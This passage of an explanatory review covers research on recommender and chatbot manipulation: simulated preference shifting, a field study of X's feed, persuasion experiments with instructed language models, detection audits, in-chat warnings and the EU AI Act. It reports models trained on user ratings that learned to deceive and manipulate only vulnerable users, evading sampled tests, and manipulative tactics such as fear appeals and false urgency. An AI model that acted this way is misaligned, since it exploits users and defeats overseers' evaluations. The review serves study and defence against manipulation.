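Carroll and colleagues simulated the users with a model borrowed from economics, in which people drift towards preferences that they expect to be easier to satisfy. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle and started all users' preferences near 130°. Users chose more predictably in two other regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there. They gave the fitted network the rule by which users pick items, given their preferences, but it had to use 7,500 records of ten choices each to learn how those preferences change.

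A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement pushed users away from their starting point and into one narrow region. Unlike the adversary in the two-option task, it had no assigned target. A recommender that optimised only for the next choice produced the same kind of shift, but much weaker.

To measure the harm, Carroll and colleagues asked how much users would have valued the same recommendations with different preferences. One standard was the preferences $u_0$ that users started with. The other was the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ that they would have developed with random recommendations, as a stand-in for natural change. If $x_t$ is the item the user picked, the penalised recommender tries to maximise the total over time of

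$$x_t \cdot u_t + x_t \cdot u_0 + x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}$$

where $u_t$ is the user's current preference and each product is high when the item suits that preference. The ordinary recommender maximises only the first term. The table gives the scores of two recommenders trained against the fitted network. It lists the true value for the simulated users next to the network's estimate.

| How well the items suit | No penalty: true | No penalty: estimated | Penalty: true | Penalty: estimated |
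|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Starting preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 14% and made the recommendations suit users' earlier preferences far better. That is encouraging because the designer could train the safer recommender without knowing how preferences change. But the method needed both records of past choices and a model of how people choose between items, and such a model is hard to get right for real users.

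The estimates for the unpenalised recommender are more worrying. The fitted network estimated engagement almost exactly but badly underestimated how far the recommender had shifted people's preferences from what they would otherwise have been. This error could go unnoticed because nobody can observe the preferences a user would have had with a different feed, whereas an operator can check engagement against real data every day. Carroll and colleagues point out that the network still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

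They acknowledge that they built a world in which a recommender benefits from shifting users' preferences, and that they can't guarantee real users change in the same way. Their result shows that if people's preferences can be shifted in this way, a recommender can learn to do it using past records and a model of how people choose, but it doesn't show that real people's preferences can be shifted like this.

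Later simulations face the same problem. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes modeling how recommendations change people either by using an existing theory or by learning the changes from data. One theory, biased assimilation, holds that people mostly take in what already fits their beliefs. A simulation that assumes this will tend to produce users who become more set in their views. Learning from data avoids building in that assumption, but only for changes that the data contain.

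### What a real feed did to its users

In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a feed in use. In the summer of 2023, users of the social network X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed recent posts from accounts they followed. The researchers paid US users to keep to one feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

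Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased their use of X and made their views on current issues more conservative. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The effect of actually using the algorithmic feed was probably a little larger, since about 15% of participants said they hadn't kept to their assigned setting most of the time.

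Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the other 3,759 people, who had already been using it. This matches an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people followed while the algorithm was on. It promoted conservative content, and users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after returning to the chronological feed. Early influence also lasted in the two-option task, because it changed what people looked at next. The asymmetry also means that experiments that only switch an algorithm off can miss an effect it has already had.

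None of this shows that X's algorithm had learned to change opinions. The study compares two complete feeds, so it can't show whether the shift helped to raise engagement, as it would in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, or followed from which posts were available. In another independent study, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, researchers moved hostile political posts up or down within X's feed and changed how people felt about the other party. So the order of posts can affect attitudes even when nobody trains a system to exploit that effect.

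### Manipulation in conversation

Most evidence about chat assistants comes from studies in which a language model is told to persuade people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such studies, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive. In another, they told it to pursue the goal with manipulative tactics. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

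Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model attempted manipulation separately from how much it influenced people. They looked for eight kinds of manipulative cue, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

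This large difference in tactics had little effect on results. The next table, calculated from the published counts, shows what share of people who initially disagreed with the side they were about to hear had switched to it by the end.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

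For policy and investments, the version of the model told to manipulate and the version given only a goal did not differ significantly, and both did better than the cards. The instruction to manipulate clearly changed more minds only for health, where the version given only a goal did no better than the cards.

Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting. The counts of cues are also rough because they came from another language model. Its labels matched expert labels on 95% of clear examples, but matched those of human raters on only 57% of difficult ones.

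People can also get their questions answered in a conversation, so the gap between the model and the cards isn't a measure of manipulation either. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people who talked about the investment understood its technical details better. Actions changed less than opinions. After talking to the manipulative model, 62% of people staked part of a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% after reading the cards, but donations to a policy campaign didn't differ significantly.

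#### More words, faster

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. AI shifted their ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had picked the topics and prepared for hours. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

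The AI had no model of how people learn and was instructed to supply information. The second experiment suggests that its main advantage was quantity. Debaters had taken a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. In the two-option task, by contrast, every designer had the same budget, so any advantage came from timing.

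It is unclear whether a model of the individual would make an AI system much more persuasive in conversation. Akbulut and colleagues describe conflicting results on personalisation. In one study, messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were considerably more persuasive than generic ones, while earlier work by Hackenburg's group found only small gains. However, these studies used fixed information about each person and did not test predictions of how that person's views would change over many conversations.

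#### Trust in wrong answers

People can become suspicious of an assistant only if they notice something wrong. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people an AI's answers with written explanations, some of which argued persuasively for a wrong answer. People trusted these wrong answers almost as much as correct answers with honest explanations. The most effective explanations sounded expert, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics.

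Trust fell when people repeatedly caught misleading explanations, and recovered after a run of honest ones. Fan and colleagues found little carryover from one task to the next. A system that rarely misled people would therefore lose little trust, and could earn it back by being helpful the rest of the time. The trust-game adversary followed the same pattern, repaying investors generously to exploit them later, although nobody had trained the explanations on people's reactions.

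### Training on users' approval

An assistant can also learn from its users, since many chat services let people rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a company could use these ratings as a reward in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with feedback from simulated users to test what this might lead to.

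The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

A made-up example shows why training can favour manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a manipulative reply gains 1 point from each of them but loses 0.1 points from anyone else. Using it on everyone changes the average rating by $0.02 \times 1 - 0.98 \times 0.1 = -0.078$, so training would discourage it. Using it only on vulnerable users raises the average by 0.02, so training would encourage that if the model can tell the two groups apart.

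Such behaviour is hard to catch by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including none of them, and otherwise it will usually include only a few. Most experiments report the average effect on users, which would look close to zero.

The targets in Williams and Carroll's study were simulated users, so the result depends on how closely those users resemble real people. If vulnerable people don't reveal themselves in conversation, or don't give manipulation good ratings, the model would have nothing to learn. Still, the study is closer than the persuasion experiments to the method behind the two-option adversary, because the model discovered its tactics by trying them on a stand-in for a person.

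### Who trained against a model of the person

The studies differ in two ways that matter here, namely how the system came by its strategy and whether the people were real.

| Work | Where the strategy came from | Whose reactions the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option adversary | Training against a model fitted to people | People's |
| Carroll and colleagues | Training against a model fitted to simulated users | Simulated users' |
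| Williams and Carroll | Training on feedback from simulated users | Simulated users' |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's own algorithm | People's |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Instructions to a language model | People's |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Instructions to a language model | People's |
| Fan and colleagues | Instructions to a language model | People's |

None of the studies of feeds or assistants trained a system against a fitted model of people and then tested it on people. The evidence that training finds ways for these systems to steer people comes from simulation. There is also evidence that feeds and assistants influence real people, but the researchers hadn't trained those systems against such a model.

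People alarmed by this can argue that the untested combination may well be stronger than either part. Language models are already more persuasive than experts when given only instructions. Platforms have far more data than Dezfouli and colleagues had, and they can retrain on users' latest reactions, which would correct many of the errors that weakened the adversary with real people. They can also try to influence users for years instead of 100 trials, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that people who know they face a machine resist less over time. A system that targets a few vulnerable users could also do serious harm without changing any average across users.

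A sceptic can reply that steering was unusually easy in the laboratory. Participants had no prior opinion about two squares, no other source of information and about a cent at stake on each choice. Real opinions rest on years of experience, and seven weeks of a different feed changed them only slightly and did not change party loyalty. People also punished extortion at their own expense. In conversation, manipulative tactics added little to the effect of ordinary argument, and in the two-option task a hand-written program did as well as the trained adversary. On this view, training against a model of people takes more work than simpler methods that already produce the same effect.

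The sceptic is right that we can't use a bias of 70% in the two-option task to estimate how far a feed or an assistant could shift someone's vote or savings, because the task removed most of what keeps those choices stable. But the small effect on X isn't an upper limit either, because it came from one algorithm in 2023 that, as far as we can tell from the study, nobody had trained to change the opinions studied.

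The alarmed reading is stronger on incentives. When a company trains a system to raise a number that depends on people's reactions, and the system can affect those reactions over time, it may learn to influence people in ways nobody asked for. The simulations show how this can happen, and the experiments with the adversaries show that a strategy learned from a fitted model can still work on real people. This is a reason to look closely at the signals that recommendation feeds and assistants learn from, even where no one intends to manipulate anybody.

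An experiment could narrow the disagreement about the size of the effect. Researchers could fit a model to records of how people's answers change over several weeks of conversation, then train an assistant against that model to steer people towards a harmless goal they have accepted, such as walking more. They could randomly assign participants to either this assistant or the same assistant without that training, given the goal only as an instruction. If the trained assistant did no better, the result would strongly support the sceptic's view of conversation. If it did clearly better, that would mean persuasion tests based on instructions alone underestimate what such systems can do.

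## Detecting a steering schedule and protecting people

People outside a company can rarely find out what its software maximises. An auditor may at best obtain a log of what each user chose and received. In the two-option task, that log omits rewards on the option the person didn't pick, which the participant couldn't see either. If someone tried the non-target option 30 times and found two rewards, the auditor can't tell whether that option rarely had a reward or the designer hid its rewards.

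The operator's own records would help much more, because they also include the rewards that users missed. Suppose the option carried 25 rewards in 100 trials. If their timing were random, someone who picked the option 30 times would find seven or eight of them on average, and would find two or fewer in only about one session in 270. One such session means little among thousands of users, but if most users find that few, chance is not a plausible explanation.

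Without those records, an auditor has to look for steering in people's behavior. In *Attractor Inversion*, George and colleagues propose fitting a small recurrent network to each user's choices and checking the network for signs of steering. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper twice, with different abstracts.

### Where a run of unrewarded choices leads

Suppose a single number, $L$, describes someone's preference. It is the logarithm of the odds that they pick the target, so 0 means a 50% chance and positive values favour the target. In an imaginary model, every unrewarded pick of the target changes it to

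$$L_{\text{new}} = 0.6\,L - 0.1$$

Someone who starts at 1 (a 73% chance of picking the target) goes to 0.5, then 0.2, 0.02 and −0.09. Someone who starts at −1 goes to −0.7, then −0.52. Both end up at −0.25, where the chance is 44%. This value is a fixed point, because the update leaves it unchanged ($0.6 \times (-0.25) - 0.1 = -0.25$), and an attractor, because other values move towards it. If the update added 0.44 instead of subtracting 0.1, the fixed point would be 1.1, and the person would still pick the target 75% of the time after a long run of disappointments.

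A fitted network can have a different fixed point for each combination of choice and outcome. Xiong and colleagues had earlier used attractors to describe human choices. George and colleagues fitted four-unit networks to compare ordinary play with play against an adversary. In the two-option task, the fixed point for unrewarded picks of one option rose from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 against the adversary (p < 0.001). If $L$ has the same meaning as in the example, and that option was the target, these values correspond to a 44% and a 75% chance of picking it.

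This fits the adversary's schedule, which rewards the target less and less often. People who have learned that a reward comes eventually have a reason to keep choosing the target without one. The toy Q-learner can't reproduce this persistence. Unrewarded picks drive the target's value down to 0, and the other option's value is never below 0, so the learner's preference for the target can't settle above 50%.

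The two abstracts differ on how much changed. One says the adversary reshapes "the entire attractor landscape". The other says that in the two-option task, the fixed points moved significantly for unrewarded choices but not for rewarded ones (p = 0.396). The narrower claim is safer, although this p-value shows only that the data contain no clear change for rewarded choices.

The go/no-go results show that a fixed point can shift a lot while people's behavior changes little. The fixed point for the rare shape moved from −2.81 to +1.32 (p = 0.013). If positive values mean pressing the key, the network would eventually press for 6% of rare shapes in ordinary play and 79% under the adversary. Yet participants made only about two more errors under the adversary than in random order. These results can both be right because the fixed point describes what would happen if the rare shape kept appearing,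 but that shape appeared on only a tenth of trials. The network had little data on long runs of it, so the 79% is largely extrapolation.

It is also unclear whether steering changes how people learn or only what the network can learn about them. An adversary creates an unusual mix of situations, and a network fitted to that mix could end up with a different fixed point even if the person follows the same rule. Researchers could check this by simulating learners whose rule never changes, then fitting one network to their choices under random rewards and another to their choices under the adversary. If the two networks had different fixed points, the difference could still serve as a sign of steering, but it wouldn't show that the adversary had changed how anyone learns.

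### Who gives in

George and colleagues report that people's baseline fixed points predict their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. Susceptibility is 0.86 units lower for each additional unit in the baseline fixed point. They suggest that an operator or regulator could use this to identify people at risk before steering begins.

If susceptibility means how far a person's fixed point moved, the correlation is less impressive than it looks. The move equals the final value minus the starting value, so people who start low will tend to move further even when the two values are unrelated. In that case, if both values varied equally, the slope would be −1 and the correlation −0.71. The reported slope of −0.86 and correlation of −0.60 together imply a correlation of only about 0.12 between starting and final values. A person's starting point would then do little to predict whether they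 end up favouring the target.

The source of the starting points also matters. The abstracts don't name the data, but the two tasks match those of Dezfouli and colleagues, whose participants faced either random rewards or the adversary. If George and colleagues used those data, no participant had both a neutral baseline and a session with the adversary. They might have simulated the adversary's effect on networks fitted to individuals, in which case the correlation has been shown for the networks' susceptibility but not yet for people's.

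### The audit and its false alarms

In the proposed audit, the auditor fits a small network to a user's log, calculates the fixed point for unrewarded choices of one option, and flags the user if that value lies outside the range found in ordinary use. George and colleagues call this framework deployable, but neither abstract reports a test on people outside the original data or how often the audit flags people whom nobody has steered.

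False alarms could make the audit useless for identifying which users were steered. Suppose a service has a million users and steers 1,000 of them. An audit that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would produce 900 correct flags and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of flagged users would have been steered. The auditor might also need hundreds of choices from each user to fit the networks.

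An auditor who only wants to know whether the service steers people has an easier task. If 5% of users normally fall outside the range, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of about seven. Finding 300 would be strong evidence that something had changed.

But the cause could be innocent. A café that gives away every tenth coffee, and says so on its loyalty card, teaches customers to make nine purchases without a reward, which might raise the same fixed point. A price rise at a competing café could also make customers more loyal without any change to the rewards. A larger sample wouldn't rule out such causes, because they affect many users in the same direction.

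The most convincing check would be a randomised comparison in which the operator had to give a random group of users a neutral schedule for a few weeks. The difference in choices between that group and the other users would measure how much the normal schedule steers people. The auditor would then need the network mainly to work out how the steering happened.

One of the abstracts also claims that monitoring fixed points could warn of steering before it visibly affects behaviour. That can't be literally true, because the network learns about a user only through the user's choices. At most, the fixed point could reveal a change that a simple average would miss, such as a growing tendency to persist without rewards while the overall share of target choices stays the same.

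### Warnings during a conversation

Another approach is to warn people while they are being influenced. Two 2026 experiments tested this in chatbot conversations, where a warning can point to a particular sentence.

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate language model detects manipulation. Their 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and prepare a presentation about social media. The researchers had scripted ten manipulative turns for the chatbot, with tactics such as flattery, false claims of personal memories and favouritism towards a brand. After each scripted turn, participants could accept or reject the chatbot's suggestion. They could also flag any message they found manipulative.

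| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative turns flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alerts reduced compliance significantly. They didn't make people flag more messages, and afterwards this group was no more likely than the others to say that manipulation had been present. Across the whole study, 80% of people flagged no manipulative turns. People who received either of the two briefings flagged more, but not significantly so, and there was only marginal evidence that they complied less. Researchers therefore need to measure recognition of manipulation separately from resistance to it. But flagging is an imperfect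 measure of recognition for people who get alerts, because they may see no point in reporting a message that an alert has just pointed out.

The alerts were often wrong. In the group that could dismiss alerts, the detector missed an average of 1.3 of each person's ten scripted turns and fired on 4.1 of the other 18, so about a third of its alerts came at turns with no scripted manipulation. The researchers read a sample of such turns and found manipulation in only about 2%. The detector had matched the script 92% of the time when they selected it from nine candidates, but only about 80% of the time in use.

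With so many false alarms, people may have become more inclined to say no. For eight of the ten manipulative turns, rejecting the suggestion counted as resistance, whether or not the person had thought about it. The hotel choice is better evidence. The chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbour, which it described in one plain sentence. Of the 30 people without help, 15 (50%) picked the praised hotel, compared with four of the 30 (13%) with dismissable alerts. Blanket refusal can't explain this difference, because everyone had to choose between two named hotels. Still, the groups were small, and nobody had to pay for the room.

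In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 488 people. Each asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing high-risk decisions on someone who asked about managing money. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw small labels on its manipulative replies and could open an explanation of the tactic and its motive.

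Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a particular statement was, from 0 to 100. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. In this study, people who saw the disclosures were better at recognizing the steering as well as resisting it. They considered the advice more biased (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3) and trusted the chatbot's good intentions less (3.5 compared with 5.0). Their intention to act on the advice also fell, but by less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics did.

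Even after the warning, people confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They argued with the content in 28.4% and showed no resistance in 40.5%. People who went along with it more often also shifted more towards its aim (r = 0.28), but confronting its motives was not reliably related to the direction of the shift. These are only correlations, and people who already disagreed with the advice had more reason to argue.

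The 78% is probably close to a best case, because the warnings didn't depend on detection. The chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the interface took the labels from that plan. A monitor made by someone else would have only the text. Smith and colleagues tried labeling from the text alone in a pilot. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers scored 0.35 to 0.49 with each other, and a language model scored only 0.01 to 0.11 with them. People who disagree this much about whether a message is manipulative can't provide reliable labels for training a detector. The dog's detector had an easier task because the scripted tactics were few and fairly blatant.

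Both groups also talked to the same manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how such warnings affect people's response to good advice. A label that lowers trust in a dishonest chatbot might also lower trust in an honest one. Researchers could measure this effect by adding an equally large group that talks to an honest chatbot, with some false labels. Another group that sees only the initial notice would show whether the detailed explanations had any additional effect.

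#### A warning for a reward schedule

Warning people about a reward schedule would be harder, because no single trial is manipulative, and an unrewarded pick looks the same whether or not the designer planned it. A useful warning would give people the missing information, for example by telling them after every ten trials how many rewards each option had carried. People would soon see that the option they were avoiding carried rewards as often as the other one, and the adversary would lose its main advantage. This warning would be easy to add to the original experiment, and the drop in bias would show how much of the steering depends on hidden rewards.

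People could also protect themselves by trying the neglected option at random moments. If they rolled a die to decide when, the adversary couldn't predict on which trials it could place a reward there without the person finding it. This would reduce earnings by almost nothing in the two-option task, where the participants with the least bias earned slightly more than the rest. It is more of a burden in daily life, since few people want to check every shop or news source they have given up on.

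### What counts as manipulation

Discussions of manipulation by AI tend to involve four elements, and definitions differ in which of them they require.

| Element | Question | What a log of choices and outcomes can show |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does the system score better if it changes what people do? | Nothing directly, because the answer lies in the training objective |
| Intent | Does the system, or its designer, choose actions for the sake of that change? | At most, that the actions adapt to each person |
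| Covertness | Do people know what the system is doing and why? | What the screen displayed, but not what people understood |
| Harm | Does it leave people worse off than they would otherwise be? | Lost money or time, if there is a fair comparison |

Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. Their definition doesn't require harm, so it would cover the fairness-seeking trustee from the trust game. Investors could gain from that trustee's goal, but they were never told what it was. The definition wouldn't cover Koster and colleagues' written rule for sharing a common pool, because players knew the rule.

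Poonsiriwong and colleagues focus on tactics that exploit mental or social shortcuts and may conflict with people's interests or autonomy. They include tactics that nobody intended, since a model can pick them up in training. Not requiring intent makes it easier to cover systems that learn from engagement or ratings, where it may be impossible to find a person who decided to manipulate anyone. It also makes the boundary with ordinary influence less clear, because a salesperson's friendliness may work through a mental shortcut too.

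The intent of a trained system is hard to define, but researchers with access to the system can test something close to it. They could retrain the two-option adversary with the other option as its target and see whether it now hides the first option's rewards. If it did, they could conclude that the system hides rewards because doing so moves people towards its target. They couldn't conclude this from a log of the original version, because the same pattern might come from a rule someone wrote for another reason.

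An auditor also needs a comparison to establish harm. The log records how many rewards a person found, but not how many they would have found under a schedule that didn't hide any. To call the difference a loss, the auditor has to decide what the person was entitled to expect.

### What the law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025. It applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a reward schedule to fall under the main ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to establish several things:

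- **A prohibited technique.** The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. Placing rewards where a model predicts that a person won't find them might qualify as manipulative, especially if the operator implies that the timing is random.
- **A distorted decision.** The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Evidence that an option seemed to pay much less often than it really did would help with the first part. The second requires a comparison with a neutral schedule.
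- **Significant harm.** The decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

The two-option adversary would fail on the last point, since its participants had only a few cents at stake. The act also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. It would be much more likely to cover a gambling app that used the same tactics to keep people betting until they were deep in debt. Harm can build up over time, so an operator couldn't defend such a schedule just by pointing out that each bet was small.

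The words "purposefully manipulative" seem to require that somebody meant to manipulate, which would be hard to prove of a system that found its own tactics. But the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) also include systems that learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example because the techniques earned good ratings during training. On that reading, an operator couldn't escape the ban by showing that it had only asked for higher engagement. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and the final interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice.

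The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's ability to decide for themselves. An advert that appeals to emotion can therefore be legal, and so can a loyalty scheme with published rules, even if its customers' fixed points would trigger the proposed audit.

A separate ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it applies even if the system uses no subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. It could apply to a schedule that targets people in financial trouble, but it would not obviously protect someone whose only vulnerability is that they respond predictably to rewards.
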